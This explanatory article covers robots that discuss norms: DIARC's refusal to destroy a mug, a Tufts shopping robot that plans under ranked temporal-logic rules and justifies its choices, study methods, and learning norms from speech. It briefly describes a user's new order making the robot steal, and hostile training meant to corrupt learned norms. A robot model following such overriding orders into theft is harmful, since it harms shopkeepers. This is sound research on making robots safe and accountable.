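# Conversations between people and robots about norms and morality

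## What a robot needs in order to talk about norms

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work, talk and live together. Part of the field concerns conversations about norms and morality, including what a robot says when someone gives it an order it should not carry out, tells it a new rule, asks why it acted as it did, or asks for its view on a moral question. Roboticists build the systems, while psychologists and linguists supply much of the theory and help test how people respond. The older systems store rules as logical statements and turn them into English with hand-written grammars. Many newer robots get their words from a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue a conversation.

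A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow. Standing on the right of an escalator is a norm in some cities. Moral norms concern serious matters such as harm, theft and honesty.

Jackson and Williams (2020) give a minimal example of a conversation about norms in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*. A simulated robot has two notebooks, two vases and a mug in front of it. A person tells it to destroy the mug. The robot answers, "I cannot destroy the mug because destroy is forbidden action."

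The person's order is a directive, an utterance meant to get the hearer to do something. The robot refuses and gives a norm as the reason. A robot may also have to do other things with norms in conversation. The person might ask which rules the robot follows, and it would have to state them. If the person said that cracked mugs are an exception, the robot would have to learn the exception, and if it was unsure whether a chip counts as a crack, it would have to ask. If the robot had smashed the mug to keep it from falling on a child, it would have to defend breaking the norm. A visitor might want the robot's advice about throwing out a colleague's mug.

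To state a norm, a robot needs a stored rule and words for it. To learn one, it needs a way to turn a sentence into a stored rule. The shopping robot in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), for example, acquires a norm when its user says "you must". To defend breaking a norm, a robot needs a record of what it did and of the norms that conflicted with the one it broke. To give advice, it has to apply its norms to someone else's conduct.

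The word "because" in the robot's reply can introduce either an explanation or a justification. An explanation states why an agent acted, such as its goal or the cause of the action: "I left the mug because my arm does not reach that far." A justification states which norm or value the action upheld, to show that the action was acceptable: "I left the mug because it is wrong to destroy other people's things." Jackson and Williams's software for harder cases, where an order has several possible meanings, builds both from one template (*cannot* do this, *because* of that) and fills the second slot with whatever ruled out the action, either a prohibition or an inability. Someone deciding whether to leave the robot unsupervised around breakable objects would want to know which of the two applied.

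People also convey things they do not say, which are called implicatures. In the standard account, by the philosopher Paul Grice, hearers infer implicatures by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. For example, "Can you get the ball?" has the form of a question about ability, but the speaker is asking the hearer to get the ball. A robot has to recognize implicatures in what people say to it. It also produces them, intentionally or not, because listeners interpret a robot's remarks much as they would a person's. So a robot that would never carry out an order can still say something that suggests it would.

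### Moral competence

Many researchers in this area start from the framework that the psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz set out in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014). Malle and Scheutz took the abilities that make people morally competent as candidates for what a robot would need, and sorted them into four components.

The first component is a system of norms, along with the language and concepts for discussing them. The language includes words for norms ("ought", "forbidden"), for violations ("wrong", "reckless") and for responses to violations ("blame", "excuse", "forgive"). The second, moral cognition, is the ability to notice that something breaks a norm and to judge the person responsible by considering whether they caused it, whether they meant to, what their reasons were and whether they could have prevented it. The third, moral decision and action,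 is the ability to choose conduct that fits the norms and carry it out, including when a norm gets in the way of a goal. The last, moral communication, is the ability to express moral judgements to other people and answer theirs, by explaining, justifying, objecting or apologising.

The scheme's two entries on language cover different abilities. A robot could have the word "forbidden" and a correct list of what it applies to, and still not know when to raise the matter, with whom, or how bluntly.

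It makes sense to treat communication as separate from acting well, because a robot could do either without the other. If the robot had met the order about the mug with silence, it would have acted just as well, since the mug would be intact, but the person could not have told whether it had failed to hear, was unable to comply, or was refusing. A person who thought the prohibition was mistaken would have had nothing to argue with, and one who did not know about it would have learned nothing. A robot might also talk admirably about honesty or harm while a different part of its software decides what its arms do, and language models have made such a robot much easier to build.

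### From an order to a refusal

The mug reply comes from DIARC (Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection), a robot control architecture associated with Tufts University, where Scheutz works. An architecture here is an arrangement of software components and the messages they exchange. Jackson and Williams used DIARC because, as far as they knew in 2020, no other robot architecture could both reason about forbidden actions and ask people what they meant. DIARC processes each utterance in a fixed order of steps.

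1. A speech recogniser, Sphinx 4, turns the sound into text.
2. A parser turns the text into a formula in logic.
3. A set of rules works out what the speaker is after. One such rule takes "Can you get the ball?" as a request for the ball. By the end of this stage "Could you please point to the box?" has become `want(human, did(self, pointTo(X)))`: the human wants it to be true that the robot has pointed to X, where X is still a blank.
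4. Reference resolution fills the blank by finding the object that the speaker means. For this the robot draws on its cameras, its long-term memory and its model of what other people have in mind. If several objects fit equally well, it needs more information.
5. The goal manager checks whether compliance would require anything forbidden. If not, the robot starts on the task, or queues it behind something more urgent. If it runs into an unforeseen prohibition halfway through, it stops.
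6. To reply, the language components run more or less in reverse, from logic back to English. The missing article in "destroy is forbidden action" is probably a trace of the formula underneath.

The fifth step works with prohibitions on both actions and states. In the scene with the mug, destroying any object is a forbidden action. The robot must also never enter the state of having obtained the fragile vase. A ban on states rules out plans whose individual steps all look harmless but that lead to a forbidden result.

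Those two entries are the robot's only information about right and wrong in this scene. They are explicit representations, meaning that each norm is a separate item which the system can look up, compare, change and put into words (whether a robot needs such items to give reasons is disputed). The robot can report that destroying is forbidden, but it has no stored reason for the ban. Jackson and Williams suggest that the vase may be too delicate for the robot to move safely, but that is their guess and not part of the robot's rule.

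The order of the steps also matters, because a robot that stops at the fourth step to ask which object the speaker meant does so before checking any norms.

Both prohibitions also apply in every context. Jackson and Williams wanted robots to learn norms that depend on context, and to follow different ones as a waiter and as a babysitter. In a later doctoral dissertation, Jackson added a norm-aware planner and a module that recognises context to a robot architecture. The resulting system can plan multi-step tasks under norms that vary with the situation, and Jackson presents this as groundwork for more informative refusals.

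Newer systems replace some of these parts and keep others. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a large language model translates what people say into symbols, and symbols back into sentences, while Soar, an older kind of reasoning program, still controls the robot. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes a version of DIARC that passes a user's command to OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The system then translates the network's internal activity into symbols for DIARC's store of beliefs. In both designs a learned model now does the translation, and errors in the symbols it produces would limit the reliability of a check like the one in step five.

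### How the experiments work

Researchers study how people react to what a robot says by showing them videos online, letting them talk to a robot that a hidden person controls, or having them interact with a robot in a laboratory.

Jackson and Williams used videos because it would have been unethical to require participants to ask a robot, in person, for something they believed to be immoral. As *M2HRI* (2026), a study of robots with artificial personalities, points out, video also shows everybody an identical interaction, so researchers can trace differences in the answers to whatever they varied. Participants are cheap to recruit, though not always attentive. In an online experiment reported in *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020), 170 of the 232 people who finished the survey had failed an attention check. A deeper limitation is that viewers are bystanders,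 watching a robot refuse someone else's order.

The evidence is mixed on whether findings from video hold in person. Wallkötter and colleagues studied how much of a mind people see in NAO, a small humanoid robot. Online, a description that gave NAO more of a mind raised the average rating from 2.14 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, and sociable behaviour on video also raised ratings. Neither effect replicated when people solved a puzzle with a real NAO. In *Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024), 385 people watched videos of a robot that needed help getting through an outside door, and a live repetition with 26 people confirmed the findings. The length of the encounter might explain the difference, because opening a door takes moments, while a puzzle gives people time to notice much more about the robot than what the experimenters changed. The camera angle does not explain it, since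 both teams filmed from the participant's point of view.

Two studies from 2026 help to show what online studies can miss. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same robot messages on 100 people online and 139 visitors in a Munich museum. The museum visitors found the messages harder to interpret, especially those that consisted only of coloured lights, but speech with gestures still worked better than lights. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), people who met a robot assistant in person found it about as helpful as an earlier online group had, but rated its trustworthiness and competence lower, at 4.87 against 5.74. The in-person group also had to handle wires, so the difference may not be due only to meeting the robot in person.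 Still, trust is close to what studies of moral talk try to measure. A video study's finding that one reply is better than another is more reliable than its measure of how much people trust the robot, but after Wallkötter's result even that comparison is worth repeating in person.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person, the wizard, controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. This lets researchers test conversations that no existing robot could manage. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one such study. Twenty-five people each had three five-minute talks with a robotic head about ethical dilemmas, such as whether machines should act as judges. The wizard sat in the next room and stayed out of sight until the participant had sat down. In two of the set-ups, the wizard pressed buttons to choose prewritten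 remarks, which the robot spoke in a synthetic voice. In the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and simply talked, and the robot's face copied the wizard's expressions. Afterwards, the experimenters told participants that a person had controlled the robot.

The two push-button set-ups differed only in whether the wizard could hear the participant or had to rely on an automatic transcript. With sound, the robot's average pause before answering fell from 6.7 seconds to 2.7. Its overall rating rose from 2.78 to 3.29 on a standard questionnaire about how lifelike, likeable, intelligent and safe it seems, although the prewritten remarks were the same. An experimenter comparing two moral arguments could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the arguments. The illusion that the robot is speaking for itself is also fragile, as 42% of users suspected a human behind the headset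 version, often because of the voice.

Riek reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments from 2001 to 2011, in which a hidden human operator, the "wizard", controlled some of the robot's behavior. Nearly three quarters used the wizard to process speech, but only about 4% reported measuring the wizard's errors. The method also raises an ethical concern. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) warns that participants who leave with an inflated idea of what robots can do may lose trust in the next robot they meet.

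In a live laboratory task, participants experience the situation themselves, and researchers can record whether they obey the robot, hesitate or argue, as well as what they think. If the robot runs by itself, the experiment also tests the robot. Wallkötter's NAO tracked the puzzle through its own camera, worked out the best moves, and told its human partner which disks to move because it could not grip them. Live experiments are slow to run, usually small, and subject to the ethical limit that led Jackson and Williams to use video. They can also use a human operator, known as a wizard, as Schreiter's museum study did, so a robot in a live study may not have produced its own messages.

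Language models have not brought the field closer to a common method. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use these models and found the work largely exploratory, with widely differing set-ups and measures. Two studies that both report "trust" may have measured it with quite different questions.

### Reading a Bayes factor

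Several experiments on robots and norms report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Usually the first hypothesis is the researchers' prediction, and the second is that the groups do not differ.

Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people one of two videos in which a man asks a robot to steal a cash box. In one video the robot refuses, and in the other it asks which cash box he means. They predicted that people who saw the refusal would think it less permissible for the robot to comply. The answers were 18.7 times as probable under this prediction as they would have been if the choice of video made no difference (a Bayes factor of 18.7).

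To find the odds that the prediction is true, one multiplies the odds one gave it beforehand by the Bayes factor. The result is 18.7 to 1, or about 95%, only if the prediction started at even odds. A sceptic who gave it one chance in ten started from odds of 1 to 9 and ends up at roughly 2 to 1, or 68%. Jackson and Williams call 18.7 "strong" evidence, in line with a common scale where "strong" begins at 10 and "decisive" at 100.

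A Bayes factor of 1 means that the data favour neither side, and a factor well below 1 is evidence for no difference. The more familiar p-value cannot provide such evidence. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference, and a high p-value may only mean that the study was too small. Neither number measures the size of a difference, so with enough participants, a shift in moral judgement too slight to matter in practice can produce a very large Bayes factor.

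## A shopping robot that answers questions about its rules

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Daniel Kasenberg and three colleagues at Tufts University describe a system they built around a simulated robot in a simulated shop. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both but has given it enough money for only one. The robot could take the other without paying, but it has a rule against that. After the trip, the owner can ask the robot what it did and why, and can change its rules by talking to it.

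Unlike the robot that refused to destroy a mug, which had nothing to weigh against its prohibition, the shopping robot has two rules that it cannot fully satisfy together. It has to decide which one to break, and most of what it can usefully tell its owner is about that decision.

### Two rules in logic

The robot stores its rules in violation enumeration language (VEL), a temporal logic, which is a formal language for statements about what holds always or eventually over a sequence of events. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, a companion paper, write the two rules like this:

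`⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))`

`⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))`

G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The letter *o* stands for any object on sale. In English, the first rule is never to leave the shop while holding an object you have not bought. The second is to leave the shop holding as many objects as possible. VEL also has operators for "in the next step" and "until", which neither rule uses.

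VEL adds the angle brackets to standard temporal logic to make the program count violations of a rule, one for each object for which the formula is false. If the second rule had used an ordinary "for every object", it would be either true or false for the whole trip. An honest robot with money for one item would then break the rule just as badly by bringing home the glasses as by bringing home nothing, so it would have no reason to buy anything. Counting also makes stealing two objects worse than stealing one.

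Only the ban on stealing is a norm in the ordinary sense, since the other rule is an errand. VEL puts both in the same form. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, count this as an advantage because a robot can then plan for its tasks, safety limits and moral rules together. But the formula doesn't mark theft as a moral matter, and only a number stored alongside the rule indicates how serious theft is.

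### How priority settles the choice

At each step the robot can pick up an object, put one down, buy one that it has picked up, or leave. These actions allow many sequences, but the two rules depend only on what the robot is holding when it leaves and whether it has paid, so there are only five possibilities to consider.

| Course of action | Objects stolen (first rule) | Objects not brought home (second rule) |
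|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one object and leave with it | 0 | 1 |
| Steal one object and leave the other behind | 1 | 1 |
| Buy one object and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

No row has two zeros, so the robot must break at least one rule. Each rule has a whole-number priority, 1 for the ban on stealing and 0 for the errand. The planner first compares violations of the higher-priority rule and uses the lower one only to break ties. That rules out the three courses of action that involve theft. Of the other two, buying one object is better than leaving with nothing. Buying the glasses and buying the watch rank equally, and the robot happens to buy the glasses.

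Each rule also has a weight, but weights matter only between rules of the same priority. If the two rules shared a priority, the program would multiply the number of violations of each rule by that rule's weight and add the results. Buying only one object would leave one missing, while buying one and stealing the other would involve one theft. The robot would steal if a missing object weighed more than a theft, and would have no preference between the two trips if the weights were equal.

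Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) explain in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* that giving theft an enormous weight would provide the same protection only if that weight exceeded the sum of everything it might be traded against. This is hard to ensure because the designer may not know in advance how many objects there will be. Arnold and colleagues illustrate priority with the example of a party. Forgetting a guest's name violates a norm, but nobody would kill the guest to avoid it, however many times they might otherwise forget.

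Strict priority works less well when the higher rule can be broken in a trivial way. If the ban on theft ranked above a rule to help injured people, the robot would not carry an unpaid bandage out to people bleeding on the pavement, no matter how many there were.

With two objects, a person can find the best trip by hand. The program converts each rule into a finite state machine, which tracks whether the robot has satisfied or broken the rule so far. It combines these machines with a model of the shop, so that each combined state includes everything about the past that the rules depend on, such as whether the robot has paid for the glasses. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, then finds the best action in every state.

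### From a formula to an English sentence

To tell its owner about a rule, the robot has to turn the formula into a sentence that a person would understand. Kasenberg and colleagues use a fixed procedure for this, which works as follows for the ban on stealing.

1. The program replaces the counting brackets with an ordinary "for every", written ∀. This gives `∀o. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))`.
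2. It moves the "not" to the front. "For every object, it is always false that..." is equivalent to "there is no object for which it is ever true that...", so the formula becomes `¬∃o. F (leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))`, where ∃ means "there is".
3. It turns the three conditions inside the brackets into one clause, roughly "I eventually leave the store while holding *o*, which I have not bought".
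4. It replaces *o* with "any thing" and drops "eventually", which English speakers usually leave out.
5. It applies the "not" to the main verb and, because the owner asked about rules, adds "must". The robot answers, "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

The third step is the hardest, because the order of the conditions matters in English but not in logic. The program puts conditions without a "not" first, and actions before states, which makes "leave" the main verb. It then attaches more facts about an object with "which" and any remaining conditions with "while". Without an ordering like this, the robot might talk about having bought something while leaving the store. The designers supply an English phrase for each basic condition, such as "I am holding *o*" for `holding(o)`.

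The program can reuse the clause in other answers by changing the verb's form. It uses the past tense for a rule the robot broke, "would have" for a rule the robot would have broken on a different trip, and an "-ing" form to compare the two.

The first step drops the part of the rule that counts items. The robot tells its owner, "I must leave the store while holding everything", but the rule it follows is to bring home as much as it can. Taken literally, its sentence implies that returning with only the glasses is no better than returning with nothing. Kasenberg and colleagues considered a more exact wording and rejected it as needlessly complex. That seems reasonable for a demonstration, though it means that a robot built to report its rules accurately describes one of them slightly inaccurately.

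### What each question requires

"What rules do you follow?" takes the least work to answer, since the program only has to translate each rule in its list. The answer joins the two rules with "and" and uses "must" in both, so the owner can't tell from it that one outranks the other.

The robot needs a record of its actions to answer "What did you do?" It replies that it picked up the glasses, bought them and left. It needs both the record and the rules to answer "What rules did you break?" The program checks each rule against the trip, object by object, and finds that the robot broke the second rule for the watch. The robot answers, "I did not leave the store while holding the watch." It names the watch because VEL's method of counting violations tracks which object caused each one.

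A "why" question is harder, because the robot has to consider something that did not happen. Someone who asks why it left the watch behind wants to know what was wrong with taking it. Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of answer contrastive, because it compares what happened with an alternative. The program looks for an answer in three stages, which Kasenberg and colleagues described in full in 2020.

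1. It checks that the premise of the question is true. If the owner asks, "Why didn't you buy anything?", the premise is false, and the robot answers, "I bought the glasses."
2. It checks whether the premise could have been false. To do this, it runs the planner with the opposite of the premise as the only rule. When the owner asks, "Why didn't you buy everything?", the planner finds no way to buy both objects, and the robot answers, "It was impossible for me to buy everything."
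3. If there was an alternative, the program adds the opposite of the premise to the robot's rules, above all the others, and plans the trip again. The result is the best trip, by the robot's own standards, on which the premise would have been false. The program then compares that trip with the real one.

The question "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" reaches the third stage. The program adds a requirement to leave with everything, which only two of the five courses of action satisfy: buying one object and stealing the other, or stealing both. The program chooses the first as the alternative because it involves fewer thefts. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, but "that would have broken more important rules".

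The owner can then ask how the robot would have done that, and the robot describes picking up both objects, paying for the watch and leaving. If the owner asks which rules it would have broken, it answers that it would have left with glasses it had not bought. If the owner asks how that would have been worse, it replies that taking the unpaid glasses is a worse violation than leaving without the watch.

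The robot gives different kinds of answers about buying everything and leaving with everything, though the two sound similar. It could not buy both objects, so its first answer is an explanation that cites this inability, but it could have left with both, so its second answer is a justification that appeals to a norm. The first answer is less helpful because it does not mention money. As Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the program does not try to find out why the alternative was impossible, so the owner does not learn that the robot could have bought both objects with a little more money.

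The robot can also admit that it had no particular reason for a choice. In one example, the best alternative to buying the glasses was buying the watch, which was just as good. When the owner asks, "Why did you buy the glasses?", the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules.

To handle follow-up questions, the program keeps what Kasenberg and colleagues call an explanation structure, which contains the type of answer, the alternative trip if there is one, and the violations on each trip. The structure stays in memory until the owner asks another "why" question, so the robot does not have to plan the alternative again for each follow-up. For each violation, the structure also contains the smallest set of facts that would prove it. For the stolen glasses, the facts are that the robot had left the shop, was holding the glasses and had not bought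 them. The robot does not yet mention these facts in its answers, although an owner who doubted the accusation might want them.

The program builds the alternative only after hearing the question, so the robot may not have considered that particular trip in the shop. But it uses the same rules, priorities and planning method that produced the real trip. Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot's answers must be connected in this way to how it makes decisions. They consider it manipulative for a robot to apologise by saying it was only trying to help if nothing in its software represents helping. They also defend comparing the real trip with the *best* alternative, since this shows the owner the smallest change that would have made a difference. It is also the fairest comparison, because a robot could make almost any decision look good by comparing it with stealing both objects.

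When the owner asks why the alternative would have been worse, the robot can only assert that one violation is worse than the other. This assertion is based on the numbers 1 and 0. The robot has no information about the shopkeeper's loss or anything else that might make stealing wrong, so it couldn't discuss the ranking any further with an owner who disagreed.

### What readers made of the answers

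Kasenberg and colleagues tested the robot's answers on 90 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They obtained usable data from 89, whose average age was 35. Each person read five conversations between a human and the robot. After each conversation, they rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

The conversations came in three versions. The first contained the system's real answers, including the follow-up questions. The second contained vague answers the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", with no explanation of what the alternative was. The third had the same content as the real answers but left the formulas almost untranslated, so the ban on stealing became "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

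| Statement | Variation in ratings due to version | Real answers against vague ones | Real answers against raw logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate." | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions." | 28% | p = .001 | p < .001 |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way." | 12% | p = .060 | p = .004 |

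The real answers did better in all six comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. The sixth, the difference in trust between the real answers and the vague ones, just missed the usual threshold of .05. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists the prediction about trust as confirmed against both alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues corrected this in their 2020 paper, where they claim an advantage in trust over only one of them.

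People unsurprisingly prefer readable English to half-translated logic. The comparison with vague answers is more interesting because both versions were in normal English. But the real answers also came with follow-up questions, so readers saw more conversation as well as more about the rules, and either could have improved the ratings. In 2020 Kasenberg and colleagues warned against taking the study as support for their method of constructing explanations, because the versions differed mainly in their language.

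The second statement also measures whether people *feel* that they understand the robot. To test their understanding, the researchers could have asked them to predict what it would do with enough money for both objects, or with none, and checked whether the real answers improved their predictions. Nobody in the study asked the robot their own questions. Finding out how people react when a robot justifies its conduct, especially after it has done something they dislike, needs experiments designed for that purpose.

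### Changing the rules by talking

The conversations in the study were all about rules the robot already had. The system in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* also lets the owner change the rules, either for real or as a thought experiment.

A thought experiment begins with "suppose" or "let's say". If the owner says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", the program temporarily changes the rules and plans the trip again. The owner can then ask the same questions as before about this imaginary trip. The robot answers that it would have left the store and would not have broken any rules. For a "why" question, by contrast, the program keeps the rules fixed and considers different behaviour.

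If the owner likes the result, they can say "make it so" to make the temporary change permanent. The robot's actual trip stays as it was. The owner sees the consequences of only one change in one shop, but even that would be useful to someone who does not think in temporal logic.

The owner can add a rule directly by saying "you must", "you should" or "you have to", or a negative such as "you mustn't" or "you can't". The program treats "should" and "must" alike, so a mild recommendation becomes as binding as an order. When the owner says, "You must not leave the store", the robot answers "Okay" and lists three rules from then on.

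The robot also applies the new rule to its past actions. When asked again which rules it broke, it now includes leaving the store, although no rule forbade that at the time. People usually distinguish between breaking a rule and having done something that a later rule prohibits. To make that distinction, the robot would need to store when it acquired each norm.

The owner removes an obligation by saying "you don't have to" and a prohibition by saying "you may" or "you can". The paper also lists "can not", meaning "free not to", as a way to remove an obligation. So "you can not leave" lifts a duty to leave, but in speech it is easy to confuse with "you can't leave", which forbids leaving.

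### Limits, and what later work has addressed

The planner can handle many more rules than the robot can discuss, so a designer could give the robot a norm that it would follow but could not put into words. In conversation, a rule can contain only one "always" or "eventually", applied to a list of conditions joined by "and", and each condition can mention at most one object. This excludes rules with "until" and rules about relations between things, such as not giving one customer's parcel to another.

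A more serious problem is that a new norm always outranks the old ones. Suppose the owner sends the robot out with no money and tells it, "You must leave the store while holding the watch." The new order ranks above the ban on stealing, so the robot's best plan is to steal the watch. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* suggests that the robot could instead show the owner what it would do with the new norm at different priorities and ask which they prefer.

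Removing a norm has the opposite difficulty, because the user must specify it exactly. The robot does not look for a near match or ask which rule the user means. "You may" only deletes a prohibition and does not create an exception to it, so an owner could not use it to let the robot accept free samples while keeping the general ban on taking unpaid goods.

A user can delete that ban. The paper proposes letting only trusted users remove norms, or making some moral norms impossible to remove. Neither would be enough on its own as long as new norms outrank old ones, because a user could leave the ban in place and add an order that overrides it.

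Restricting changes to trusted users also has a drawback. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on a dropped kerb to wait for a crossing light, blocking a student in a wheelchair who needed the kerb to get off the street. A robot that could learn "you must not block the ramp" might have moved, but one that learned only from trusted users would not have accepted the rule from the student, who was a stranger.

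Researchers at Northwestern University have since worked on several of these problems in other systems. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built moral prohibitions into a program that learns norms, along with rules for reasoning about what is obligatory or permitted. They tested it with a questionnaire adapted from research on moral development, which measures whether someone can reach moral conclusions when other people testify to the opposite. The program still judged moral situations correctly after hostile training, and it could still learn conventions. This approach is close to the proposal for norms that users cannot remove. However, the designers choose those norms, and a user would have trouble correcting a bad choice.

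*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents a formal method for resolving the conflicts that arise when people add exceptions or change their minds. The shopping robot settles such conflicts by always favouring the latest instruction. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the same researchers argue that earlier work on planning with norms ignored how norms change. The shopping robot is a small exception, since it can plan again under rules that its owner has just changed.

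In 2021, the Tufts system that Arnold and colleagues described still required users to phrase their questions in specific ways and had no model of what its listener already knew. It also assumed that the robot could observe its world completely and predict the result of every action. Arnold and colleagues considered dropping those assumptions pivotal to putting the system on a physical robot. Language models could help the system handle freely phrased questions, but better translation would not determine whose instructions the robot should trust or how it should rank them.

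The program is also slow, because it treats each rule as a separate rule for every object. With ten objects in the shop, two rules become twenty. If the machine tracking each of those has two states, there are up to about a million combinations to consider, before counting anything else about the shop. In the slides for their 2020 talk, Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner impractical for nontrivial domains.

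## Teaching a robot a norm by telling it

The shopping robot turns a sentence such as "you must not leave the store" into a rule that applies everywhere and outranks the rules it already had. This works only if the sentence contains everything the robot needs. Suppose a visitor to a library tells a robot, "You can't talk here." The robot can't tell whether "here" means the reading room or the whole building, whether it may answer a question at the front desk, or how much it would matter if it spoke anyway. It also can't tell whether the visitor is reporting the library's rules or just wants quiet.

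Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, consider such gaps unavoidable because an instruction always leaves the context and the action partly unspecified. They also think people rarely state norms aloud.

Watching people cannot replace being told about norms, because when everyone obeys a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. What people visibly do may also be simply what they want to do. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Scolding reveals a prohibition only after someone has broken it, and people are rarely praised for following norms such as queueing. A robot therefore needs people to tell it about norms, and it needs to store what they say in a way that leaves room for what they left out.

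### Norms tied to contexts

Malle, Bello and Scheutz treat every norm, such as being quiet in a library, as tied to a context. When they asked people what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms mentioned applied to only one scene. A robot could therefore ignore most of its norms most of the time, as long as it activated the right ones.

Malle and colleagues describe two ways a robot could work out which norms apply. It could collect cues (the room, the time, who is present, its own role) until one context seems likely, and then activate all the norms for that context. Or each cue could activate its own norms, so that someone else's phone activates one set and a person giving a speech activates another, without the robot deciding what kind of place it is in. The second method avoids one big mistake about the context, but it works only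 if the cues in a place together activate the right set of norms. As of 2019, nobody knew which method people use.

### How sure the robot should be

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, represent a norm as a context, an action, a label (obligatory, permitted or forbidden) and an interval between 0 and 1. The interval records how well the evidence supports the label. In their library example, "yelling is forbidden" has the interval [0.9, 1], and "talking is forbidden" has [0.3, 0.6].

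The lower end of the interval is the support for the label, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. The gap between them is what the evidence leaves unsettled, so a robot that has heard nothing starts at [0, 1]. A single probability of 0.5, by contrast, could mean that the robot has heard nothing or that it has heard from a hundred people who were evenly split. This method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory.

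Each new piece of evidence moves both ends of the interval. For a plain yes or no, the paper's rule of combination comes down to this:

new end = *p*₁ × old end + *p*₂ × answer

The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the robot relies on its earlier belief and on the new answer. Suppose they are 0.8 and 0.2, and two people tell the robot whether it may speak in the library.

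| "Speaking in the library is permitted" | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has said anything | 0 | 1 |
| A visitor says, "You can talk here" | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.00 |
| A librarian says, "You can't talk here" | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.80 |

The interval is now centred on 0.48. If the librarian had spoken first, the final interval would have been [0.20, 0.84], centred on 0.52, because the latest speaker counts slightly more. Giving the latest speaker more weight is useful when norms change over the years, but hard to defend when two people speak a minute apart.

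The width is 0.64 in either order, and it would be the same if both people had said yes, which gives [0.36, 1]. With fixed weights, the width depends only on how many people have answered, and disagreement affects where the centre lies. A robot with a wide interval should ask more people. If the interval is narrow and near the middle, asking more people will probably not help, because people disagree.

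Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on answers from an online survey, in which people looked at pictures and said whether certain actions were permitted there. They mention spoken instruction only as a possible extension. In the survey, 42% of people said talking was permitted in the library, and a simulated agent ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64]. Everyone said reading was permitted, and the agent ended with [0.63, 1.0], an interval of the same width.

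A second agent was unsure where it was while passing from the library into a boardroom, so it counted some of the same answers towards both places. Everyone permitted talking in the boardroom. This confusion about the context made the second agent more confident than the first, but wrong about the library. Its interval for talking there ended at [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than the first agent's and does not contain the true figure of 0.42. The same could happen to a robot that hears "you can talk here" and misjudges which place "here" refers to.

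### How strong is "should"?

The interval doesn't measure how much a norm matters. Everyone might agree that humming is mildly discouraged in a library, while only one person has mentioned a strict ban on photographing manuscripts. The robot would then have better evidence for the humming norm than for the stricter ban, so it needs separate numbers for how well supported a norm is and how much it matters.

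A speaker's choice of words is one clue to how strong a norm is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz found that people largely agree on how to rank phrases by strength, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a program that learns norms from English sentences but makes coarser distinctions. It classifies "should", "ought to" and "must" as obligatory, and "should not", "cannot" and "do not" as impermissible, so it would treat advice as an order, as the shopping robot does.

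The program takes "can" and "may" to imply that an action is optional, an inference known as an implicature. Strictly, a required action is also permitted, but someone who thought you were obliged to eat on the bus would be unlikely to tell you only that you *may*. The program also stores how common an action is separately from whether it is allowed, so it can learn both "you should not steal" and "people sometimes steal" without a contradiction.

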